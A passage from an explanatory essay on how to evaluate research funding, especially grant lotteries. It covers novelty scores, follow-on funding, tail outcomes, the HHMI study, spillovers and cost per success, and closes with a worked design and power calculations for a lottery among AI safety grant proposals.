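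Experts also find it hard to separate novelty from quality. The machine-learning conference ICLR asked reviewers to score novelty in 2022 and 2023. Liu and Zhai selected papers that reviewers agreed were either very novel or not novel at all, and checked whether the high-scoring papers were accepted and the low-scoring ones rejected. This held for 93.5 percent of the papers selected on technical novelty and 97 percent of those selected on empirical novelty. Because novelty ratings partly measure how valuable experts think the work is, a funder that wants to know whether research paid off should ask them about its value directly.

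### Staying in research and follow-on funding

Evaluators can easily record whether a researcher stays in research, and they can do so within a few years. This outcome is most useful for early-career applicants, since established scientists seldom leave. But staying does not show that a researcher's work is valuable, or that she would have done less good in another job.

Follow-on funding is harder to interpret. A winner may raise more money later because the grant led to better work, because it made her CV look stronger, or because she applied more often. In the Dutch cutoff study, narrow winners applied more often and also did better when they applied. The total is a product of these separate quantities:

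follow-on funding per person = applications per person × success rate × average award

A lottery study that records applications as well as awards can measure how winning the draw affects later applications. Suppose that 60 of 100 winners apply for a later grant and 24 get one, while 40 of 100 losers apply and 10 get one. Winning then raised the share who applied by 20 percentage points. This estimate is free of selection bias because it includes everyone in the draw.

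Among people who chose to apply for a later grant, 40 percent of lottery winners and 25 percent of losers succeeded. If everyone who would apply after losing would also apply after winning, 40 of the 60 winners who applied would have done so either way, and the other 20 applied only because they won. Nobody can tell which applicants are which, so the 40 may have received anywhere from 4 to all 24 of the winners' later grants, a success rate between 10 and 60 percent. Since the rate for losers was 25 percent, winning may have lowered or raised these applicants' chances.

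The funder could separate better work from a stronger CV by having experts score the later proposals twice, once with the applicant's name and past grants visible and once without. If the winners' advantage appears only when the experts can see past grants, the experts are probably responding to the award itself. These scores would still cover only people who submitted later proposals.

### Why averages can miss the value of speculative work

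Consider two portfolios of ten projects each, one cautious and one speculative.

| | Cautious portfolio | Speculative portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 30 for every project | 2 for nine projects, 282 for one |
| Mean | 30 | 30 |
| Median | 30 | 2 |
| Projects with more than 100 citations | 0 | 1 |

The means are equal, so a comparison of average citations would show no difference. The median strongly favours the cautious portfolio. Averaging the logarithms of the citation counts, a common way to handle skewed data, also favours it and gives the speculative portfolio a typical value of about 3 citations. But if the large success opened a new field, it could easily be worth more than all ten cautious projects together.

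To look for such successes in a lottery study, an analyst can choose a threshold in advance, such as publishing a paper among the most-cited 1 percent in its field and year, and compare the shares of winners and losers who reach it. She can also compare the 90th percentile of winners' outcomes with that of losers' outcomes, or compare the spread of outcomes in the two groups. Randomisation inference works for all of these comparisons because she can recalculate any statistic for each simulated draw.

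The spread of outcomes can widen even when nobody takes more risks. If a grant raised everyone's output by 20 percent, the standard deviation would also rise by 20 percent. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this effect. A wider spread could also come entirely from more failures, so the analyst should look at the top and bottom of the distribution separately.

All these comparisons are imprecise because they depend on few people. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, detecting a given shift at the 90th percentile takes about 2.9 times as many researchers as detecting the same shift in the mean, and at the 99th percentile about 14 times as many. For spread, the standard error of the logarithm of a group's standard deviation is approximately

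√((κ − 1) / 4n)

where n is the number of people in the group and κ is the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In that case, a draw with 240 winners and 480 losers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 17 percent rise in the standard deviation. Citations are much more skewed. With a kurtosis of 50, the standard deviation would have to more than double.

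Counting rare successes is no easier. In a draw with those odds, detecting even a tripling of a 1 percent breakthrough rate takes about 2,000 entries. A funder of speculative research should therefore plan to pool many draws before judging how its grants affect the best outcomes.

### Do the terms of a grant matter as well as the amount?

The best-known evidence on what encourages exploration comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research. In the 1990s, it appointed scientists for about five years at a time and let them change projects freely. The first review was lenient, and HHMI phased out funding over two years for anyone who failed a review. By contrast, a typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew after a failure.

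*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on the NIH for funding. The economists dropped scientists with no good counterpart in the other group, weighted the rest to make the groups similar, and measured how each group's output changed.

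| Papers | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Most-cited 25% | +31% |
| Most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Most-cited 1% | +97% |

The number of papers in the top 1 percent rose much more than the total, which is what a funder of speculative work hopes for. The gap between the groups appeared only four to five years after appointment. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

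Azoulay and colleagues also found that HHMI scientists published about 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. They take this as a sign of riskier projects. But in the same kind of comparison, HHMI scientists published about 25 percent more papers overall, so much of the increase in failures may come from publishing more.

Follow-on funding would have given the opposite impression of the programme. HHMI scientists later received about a third less NIH money than the comparison group. From 2003 to 2008 they submitted 3.2 applications each for the NIH's standard grant, compared with 5.1 in the comparison group, and reviewers scored their applications worse. They needed the money less and may have put less effort into their applications.

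Universities nominated HHMI's scientists and a jury picked those it thought most promising, rather than choosing at random, so the jury may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. According to the blog Nintil, the evidence for awards of this kind is not very strong, because the funders may have picked people who would have succeeded regardless. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, so the effect of lenient terms is hard to separate from the effect of more money. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that terms matter.

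In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how a hypothetical grant of randomly chosen size and length would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not others, more willing to take risks. Changing the size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent moved the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. This does not contradict the HHMI result, since HHMI changed several terms at once and by much more. A funder could test terms on real grants by drawing lots among its grant holders, giving half the usual terms and the other half the same total funding over a longer period with a lenient first review.

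### What a comparison of individuals cannot see

Comparing winners with losers assumes that one person's grant does not change another's output. Suppose there is one loser for every winner and each grant adds 2 papers to the winner's output. If winners share data that lets each loser write half a paper more, the comparison gives an effect of 1.5 papers, although each grant added 2.5 in total. If winners instead hire assistants whom the losers needed, and each loser writes half a paper fewer, the comparison gives 2.5, although each grant added only 1.5.

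Such links are common among successful scientists. In the HHMI study, 59 of the 73 appointees had coauthored papers with at least one member of the comparison group. Speculative work may have especially large spillovers. According to Social Science Space, a highly novel paper had 26 percent higher odds of being cited by other very highly cited papers than a non-novel paper with the same number of citations. If losers wrote some of those later papers, comparing individual winners with losers would count this benefit against the grant.

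A losing applicant's record also does not show whether someone else pursued her idea. If another laboratory pursues it successfully, the field may have lost very little, but her output is the same as if nobody had. A funder could check by searching the literature for work that closely matches each winning and losing proposal, whoever wrote it. If the losing ideas appear as often and as soon as the winning ones, the grants changed who did the research but not whether it happened.

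A programme can change a whole field by attracting newcomers or making a topic respectable. Winners and losers both benefit from that, so comparing their outcomes does not measure this effect. To measure it, the funder has to randomise larger units. It could collect and screen proposals in many topics, randomly choose half the topics for funding, and then hold a draw among the proposals in each chosen topic.

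Suppose winners in the chosen topics later publish 7 papers each, losers in those topics 5.5, and applicants in the unfunded topics 5. The usual comparison, of winners with losers, gives an effect of 1.5 papers. Comparing both groups with applicants in the unfunded topics shows that winners gained 2 papers and losers gained half a paper from having funded colleagues. The funder could also count all the important papers in each topic, including those by people who never applied.

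Topics should be far enough apart that researchers rarely move between them. If 10 people leave an unfunded topic for a funded one, the difference between the topics grows by 20 people although the total stays the same. Randomising by institution has a similar limit, as it captures help between colleagues in one department but misses effects on rivals elsewhere. A funder that takes nominations from universities, as HHMI did, could randomly give some universities extra places.

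These designs need many more researchers than an individual draw, because people in the same topic tend to have similar outcomes. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of researchers per topic and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a topic. With 20 researchers per topic and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so a study that would need 720 researchers in an individual draw would need about 2,100, spread over 105 topics. It would need still more if only a minority in each funded topic won, since the average effect would be smaller.

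### From an effect to a return

An analyst who tests six measures over two follow-up periods has 12 chances to find a significant effect by luck. Research on science funding has no standard set of measures to use instead, according to *Metascience Sandpit*, My Research Connect's notice of a 2026 funding call.

The funder should therefore name its main outcome before the draw, along with the follow-up period, any threshold for success and how it will count people who publish nothing. Other outcomes can still be useful if the funder labels them as exploratory. The funder should not reward grant holders for scoring well on the main outcome, since they might change how they write or cite to raise their scores. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* lists such perverse incentives among the risks of novelty indicators.

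Even a well-measured effect does not show that a grant paid off. The funder also needs a value for each unit of the outcome and a cost:

net benefit per grant = effect × value per unit − cost

Suppose a £150,000 grant raises the chance of a major success from 1 to 3 percent. Each grant then produces 0.02 extra successes on average, so an extra success costs £150,000 / 0.02 = £7.5 million. The grants paid off if a major success is worth more than that. A lottery can be used to estimate the increase in successes, but someone still has to judge what a success is worth. If the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, an extra success could cost from £4.3 million to £30 million.

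The cost of an extra success depends on whether we count the original funder's spending or society's. If a fifth of the losers find equivalent grants elsewhere, winning the draw increases total spending on a researcher by only £120,000 on average, because some winners would otherwise have used another funder's money. An extra success then costs society £6 million, although the original funder still pays £7.5 million. A full account would also include the time people spend writing and reviewing proposals.

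Speculative grants can also earn a positive return without being the best use of the money. If ordinary grants produced equally valuable successes at £5 million each, the funder would do better to expand those. HHMI scientists published many more highly cited papers than NIH-funded researchers but, as Azoulay and colleagues note, no more papers per dollar. Whether the HHMI programme was a better investment than NIH grants therefore depends largely on how much more a highly cited paper is worth than an ordinary one.

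## What could a lottery among AI safety proposals show?

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of their work is so speculative that funders expect most projects to produce little. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial or a cutoff study of this funding. A lottery among about 190 fundable proposals could show whether grants make people more likely to still be working on a problem two years later, but not whether they make a catastrophe less likely, which is what many of these funders care about most.

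### How AI safety funders judge their results

The broadest review of the evidence covers training programmes rather than research grants. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Donors have put at least $70 million into such programmes, but none of the 17 had published an evaluation that used a comparison group, followed up rejected applicants or assigned anyone at random. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. The closest study she found, by Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), used difference-in-differences on a survey of people who attended effective altruism conferences, but it did not use the conferences' admission decisions to form its groups.

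MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with research mentors, publishes more than most. In its 2024 alumni survey, which 46 percent of alumni answered, 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS reports that 10 percent thought the programme had saved them more than six months, and 14 percent thought it had saved them one to six months. A 2025 survey drew 123 responses from alumni who chose to take part. An unsigned analysis of the MATS data treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

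These surveys ask people to guess what they would have done without the programme, and some answers suggest that many would have stayed in the field. Thomas-Walters notes that 30 percent of alumni would have joined MATS without a stipend. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars how they might otherwise have spent those months, 24 percent named independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent named it with one. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Among scholars who stayed on for a 2024 extension, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, according to MATS. Nobody can tell how much of that 61 percent the programme caused without a similar figure for applicants who narrowly missed a place.

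AI Safety Camp has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, far less than the best-funded programmes. It is the only programme in the audit that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors had no comparison group, and they warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more involved afterwards might have done so anyway.

Funders mostly publish counts of grants. When EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, it reported that the fund, which specialised in small, speculative projects, had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds believes that the fund was highly impactful and notes that many organisations got their first money from it, but its announcement doesn't compare them with rejected applicants. In *Navigating Transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy)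 reports having made more than 570 grants. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the investigations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether these had a credible comparison group. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, is too young to have two-year results.

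Thomas-Walters proposes a cutoff study of past applicants. The programmes already hold numerical scores for the people they rejected, and public profiles show who works in AI safety 18 months later. Programmes would need fresh consent or a documented legal justification to use the scores this way. The study would be cheap and could start now, but it would probably be imprecise. About 600 people reached the last stage of selection for a recent MATS cohort. If a cutoff study needs 9 to 17 times as many people as a lottery, as in the education studies, studying those 600 would be only as informative as a lottery among 35 to 67 people. She therefore recommends pooling several programmes.

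### How large a draw could each funder hold?

A lottery needs more fundable proposals than grants, and some funders have that many. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes a round with 654 applications and 42 grants, in fields well beyond AI. Many of the rejected proposals had great ideas, but the funder ran out of money, had conflicts of interest or could not evaluate them in enough depth.

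The Alignment Project has the clearest figures. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If reviewers had judged all 101 fundable and funded 20 outright, 81 proposals could have entered a draw for the other 40 grants. The pool would have been smaller if some of the 41 unsuccessful proposals had been judged not worth funding. AISI had planned to open another round in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026.

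Selection data from MATS (2026) show about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, so one central draw would not work, but a mentor who would gladly take either of two candidates could choose by coin toss. If MATS made 57 offers outright and filled the other 63 places this way, the 63 pairs would be as informative as one draw among 126 people.

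The Long-Term Future Fund's successor at EA Funds starts with about $1 million. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. At $50,000 each, the first million would pay for 20 grants. Because the fund accepts applications all year, it would have to hold the lottery in batches, for example by drawing two winners from every four fundable proposals. Some funding rounds have even fewer recipients. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees sharing more than $5 million.

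The best prospect for such a lottery is a platform that several donors share. *Lightcone Commons* describes one with an expected first round of about $20 million and further rounds every three months. If donors set aside a quarter of the first round for $50,000 grants, they could fund 100 winners.

The table shows each scheme's power to detect a difference if 60 percent of winners and 40 percent of losers are still working on their problem after two years. The calculations assume two fundable proposals for every grant, except for the Alignment Project and MATS.

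| Scheme | Possible draw | Power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, one cohort | 22 proposals for 11 grants | 16% |
| Transformative AI Fund, first $1 million | 40 proposals for 20 grants | 25% |
| Alignment Project, first round | 81 proposals for 40 grants | 45% |
| MATS, one cohort | 126 people for 63 places | 63% |
| Lightcone Commons, a quarter of one round | 200 proposals for 100 grants | 82% |

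Only the last of these reaches the usual standard of 80 percent in one round, and it depends on the platform attracting 200 small proposals that reviewers consider fundable. Coefficient Giving's total of 570 grants can't be used as the pool size for one round, because it covers many rounds and leaves out rejected proposals.

### The US National Science Foundation's plans

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences, could in principle run larger experiments than any of these funders. In a 2026 public letter to the research community, its acting head, Brian Stone, wrote that a new Office of Metascience would assess the foundation's new initiatives, expand those that work and drop those that don't. Metascience is the study of how science works, including how funders choose projects.

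The foundation has also released 12 calls for proposals worth more than $1.5 billion. Many will allow what NSF calls "structured experiments" with proposal design, the length of awards, review methods and the speed of funding. NSF is separately piloting ways to rescue unconventional proposals that a panel seeking consensus might reject. NSF does not promise random assignment in the announcement, and experiments on review methods would test how proposals are selected rather than what a grant adds.

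*Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests a similar list of experiments. Its most useful idea for a grant lottery is that a metascience unit could pay for a trial's control group, so the participating programme would not have to use its own budget. It also recommends that agencies organise their records on unsuccessful applications, which outside researchers can rarely see.

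An older proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants*, comes closer to a lottery. It includes a draft bill from February 2022 and would have given good but unfunded proposals a second chance in a draw. The memo cites an NSF report that rated nearly 70 percent of proposals as equally meritorious, though only a third received funding. At those rates, about 367 of 1,000 proposals would be good but unfunded. A draw among them for 40 extra grants would have 68 percent power to detect the difference between 60 and 40 percent. The memo's main comparison is between lottery winners and ordinary grantees, but the draw would also allow comparing the winners with the 327 losers.

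It is unclear how much AI safety work NSF's 12 current calls would support. Their announcement presents AI as a research tool and does not mention AI safety. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) describes the calls as a mix of long awards for ambitious work and short grants for testing ideas quickly. Two other NSF programmes cover related subjects, but their latest deadlines have passed. These were 28 September 2026 for Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (William & Mary, *Funding Opportunities for Faculty*) and 10 September for Future Computing Research (William & Mary, *Current Funding Opportunities for Faculty*). An AI safety lottery is therefore more likely to start with a private donor or a group of donors.

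### A trial with 100 proposals

Suppose a group of donors invites speculative AI safety proposals for grants of $50,000 over one year. Each applicant may submit one proposal and agrees in advance to a lottery and to two years of follow-up. Two reviewers decide whether each proposal is fundable, rejecting any they expect to do more harm than good. They find 110 fundable proposals and choose 10 to fund outright. The other 100 enter the lottery for 50 grants. The 60 grants cost $3 million in total.

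The donors record the outright awards before the draw, so nobody can later confuse them with lottery wins. They then hold separate draws for technical research (60 proposals for 30 grants) and for policy and other work (40 proposals for 20 grants). This keeps the winners and losers balanced by type of work and gives every proposal in the draws a 50% chance of a grant.

Losers learn that reviewers considered their proposals fundable and may seek money elsewhere, but they cannot enter the same donors' draws for a year. Without that rule, a platform with a round every three months would soon lose its comparison group, because a proposal that kept entering at even odds would have a 94 percent chance of winning within four rounds. The rule is a real burden on applicants, since people in this field do try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, more than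 a quarter of recent MATS applicants had applied before.

Someone other than the donors should keep the records. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, both established funds, are closing. A university or research institute would be more likely than a fund to still exist, and to have staff assigned to the study, when the two-year follow-up is due.

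Before the draw, the evaluators publish their outcomes and analysis with a timestamp.

| Outcome | Follow-up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Still working on the problem (main outcome) | 2 years | The applicant spends at least half of working time on the problem named in the proposal |
| Proposed work took place | 1 year | The applicant completed the first milestone in the proposal |
| Working full-time in AI safety | 1 and 2 years | Public profiles and a short questionnaire |
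| Usefulness of the results | 2 years | Five experts rate each applicant's two best pieces of work without knowing who won |
| Use by other researchers | 2 years | People outside the applicant's team build on, test or reuse the work |
| Other funding | 1 and 2 years | The questionnaire and donors' records |

The main outcome is measured at two years, a year after the grant ends, because winners are paid to work on the problem during the first year. A gap between winners and losers at the end of the first year would show only that people do the work they are paid for. Measuring a year later tests whether winners continue after the money runs out.

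Persistence is an imperfect measure of success, because a funded researcher may quickly find that an idea does not work and should then drop it. The definition therefore counts people as persisting if they change their method but stay on the same problem. The evaluators also record who moves to other AI safety work, and the experts can give credit for a clear negative result.

Following up with all 100 entrants, including the losers, would cost about $60,000, or 2 percent of the money spent on grants. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's post suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to answer a survey. Paying every entrant that amount at each follow-up would cost $10,000 in total. Five expert ratings of each entrant would cost another $50,000, if each rating takes an hour and experts charge $100 an hour.

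### How clear would the answer be?

Suppose that after two years 60 percent of the winners and 40 percent of the losers still work on their problem, or 30 people against 20. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.098

The expected difference of 0.20 is 2.04 standard errors, barely above the 1.96 needed for significance, so the trial's power is only about 53 percent. For 80 percent power, the number needed in each group is

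7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94

Randomisation inference is slightly more demanding here. If the trial found 30 against 20, comparing that result with those from other possible draws would give a p-value of 0.07, because only 50 people in the trial would still be working on their problem and the count in each group can change only by whole people. Power would fall to about 46 percent, and reaching 80 percent would take about 104 people per group.

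The numbers change quickly with the size of the effect.

| Winners with the outcome | Losers with the outcome | Power with 50 in each group | Needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 91% | 36 |
| 60% | 40% | 53% | 94 |
| 60% | 46% | 29% | 196 |
| 50% | 40% | 17% | 385 |

The first row is a plausible guess for whether the proposed work took place within a year. In the Austrian survey, 56 percent of grant holders said their project would not have happened without the grant. If AI safety applicants are similar, a trial with 100 proposals would probably give a clear answer about whether the work took place, but not about whether people stayed.

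The donors should therefore commit to two rounds from the start, which would give 100 winners, 100 losers and 82 percent power on the main outcome. They should test that outcome only after both rounds. If they tested after each round and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5 to about 8 percent.

With 50 people in each group, a comparison of expert ratings could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Applicants who produced nothing receive the lowest rating and stay in the comparison.

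### What the trial could show

The trial could show how often funded work would have gone ahead without the grant, a figure that no AI safety funder seems to have published. If 80 percent of winners and 75 percent of losers completed their first milestone, the grants would mostly have paid for work that would have happened anyway. The donors could then look for applicants with fewer alternatives or offer larger grants to fewer people.

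The lottery could also be used to estimate the cost of keeping one more person in the field. If a $50,000 grant raises the chance that its holder is still working on the problem from 40 to 60 percent, each extra person costs $50,000 / 0.2 = $250,000. With 100 proposals, the 95 percent interval for the effect would be about 1 to 39 percentage points, so the cost could range from about $130,000 to more than $6 million. A second round would narrow this range greatly, mainly by ruling out the highest costs.

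The expert ratings and the records of use by other researchers could show whether the additional work was any good. A trial that measured only retention could mislead a donor. It would count a grant as a success for keeping people on a problem for years, even if their results interested nobody.

### What it could not show

A lottery could not directly measure the effect of grants on catastrophic risk, because a discovery that made a catastrophe less likely would protect winners and losers alike. That measurement would require many separate worlds, some with the grants and some without. Expert raters can only judge which work seems likely to help. Kidd warns that such judgements may be wrong, because researchers still disagree about whether a technique as familiar as training models on human feedback has made AI safer.

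The trial would also provide little evidence about rare breakthroughs, which may be the main reason to fund this work. EA Funds expects most of its new fund's grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional success large enough to make up for the rest. Even if a grant tripled the chance of a breakthrough from 1 to 3 percent, the chance that none of the 50 winners had one would be 22 percent.

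Some people who run these programmes think the value comes from a few exceptional participants. MATS considered it plausible that its top one to five scholars account for most of its impact. A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good wrote that its best three participants often matter more than the other 12 combined. If reviewers can recognise such people, a trial that funds the most promising proposals outright would leave them out of the lottery. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may change more for people near the cutoff. Both arguments are reasonable, and no published data show which effect is larger.

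The field may also gain less than the winners do. Thomas-Walters argues that a job placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. A lottery helps test the first condition but not the second. Suppose that without any grants 25 people in each group would still be working on their problem, and that the grants create no new jobs. If 5 winners take jobs that 5 losers would otherwise have had, 30 winners and 20 losers will still be working on their problem, the same result as before, but the total will still be 50. Evaluators could look for this displacement by asking employers whom they would have hired instead, but a full answer would require randomising whole topics or institutions.

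### Objections

Most AI safety funders arguably have too few proposals for a lottery. A draw for 11 grants would be a waste of effort if the funder analysed it alone, but several funders could pool their draws. The shared platform already brings many small proposals together, and *Closing the LTFF* reports that, where applicants gave permission, almost all of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications moved there.

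The same platform also makes it easier for losers to find other money, because a donor who likes a losing proposal can fund it straight away. If 30 percent of losers find equivalent money, and that money raises anyone's chance of staying by 20 percentage points, the share of losers who stay rises from 40 to 46 percent. The trial would then need 196 people per group instead of 94 (third row of the table above). The participating donors could put one joint budget into the draw and agree not to fund its losers from the same round. This would be better than asking every donor to refuse the losers, which would be harsh and hard to enforce. The platform's records and the questionnaire would reveal most of the money that losers found elsewhere, which the analyst needs to know for the usual correction.

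Kidd's main objection to randomising entry to MATS is time. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters and waiting 6 to 18 months for results is too long. This is a strong reason not to delay grants until a trial has results, but a lottery need not delay them. The winners get their money as soon as they would have under a committee, and the one-year results arrive while donors are still making grants. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. If even a small part of that goes to AI safety, evidence from a $3 million trial could improve decisions about much larger sums. But a donor who expects the decisive events within two years would gain little from the main outcome and would do better to rely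 on the one-year results or a study of past applicants.

AI tools that help people write papers faster would make publication counts less meaningful. They would also bias the comparison if winners used them more than losers, which could happen because grant money can pay for better tools and more computing. Winners might then publish twice as many papers with no more insight. The trial avoids much of this problem by having experts rate each applicant's two best pieces of work instead of counting papers. Experts may still mistake fluent writing for a good idea, so they should check each piece's central claim and, where possible, rerun the code.

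Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, and a grant could lead its holder to a job that mostly advances capabilities. An evaluation that records only employers can easily miss this. In the 2025 MATS survey, for example, 94 percent of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Nearly everyone was in both categories, and the figures don't show what their work was for. The trial should record what people do as well as who employs them, and the experts should rate each piece of work separately for its likely benefit to safety and its likely contribution to capabilities. A donor would still have to decide how much contribution to capabilities to accept for a given benefit to safety.

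The last objection is that a draw will turn away promising proposals while funding weaker ones. The donors would fund 50 of these 100 proposals either way, so the size of the loss depends on how well reviewers can rank proposals they have already judged fundable. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows in three cohorts. If reviewers could rank proposals equally well, their top 50 would on average turn out 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations better than a random 50, which could be a substantial loss. Reviewers might do better, since mentors rated only people who had already passed a demanding selection, which makes prediction look harder than it is. But these figures are about how well people perform, and a donor loses value from the draw only if the people who perform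 better also gain more from a grant.

The best researchers may also be hard to spot. Thomas-Walters cites a comparison of early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, in which the two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Two people are weak evidence, but they suggest a committee would miss some of the best proposals too. The outright awards ensure that the few proposals reviewers feel sure about are funded without entering the lottery. A donor who feels sure about most of the pool should fund more of it outright and accept a smaller trial, but one who would struggle to justify ranking the 40th proposal above the 60th loses little by drawing lots between them.
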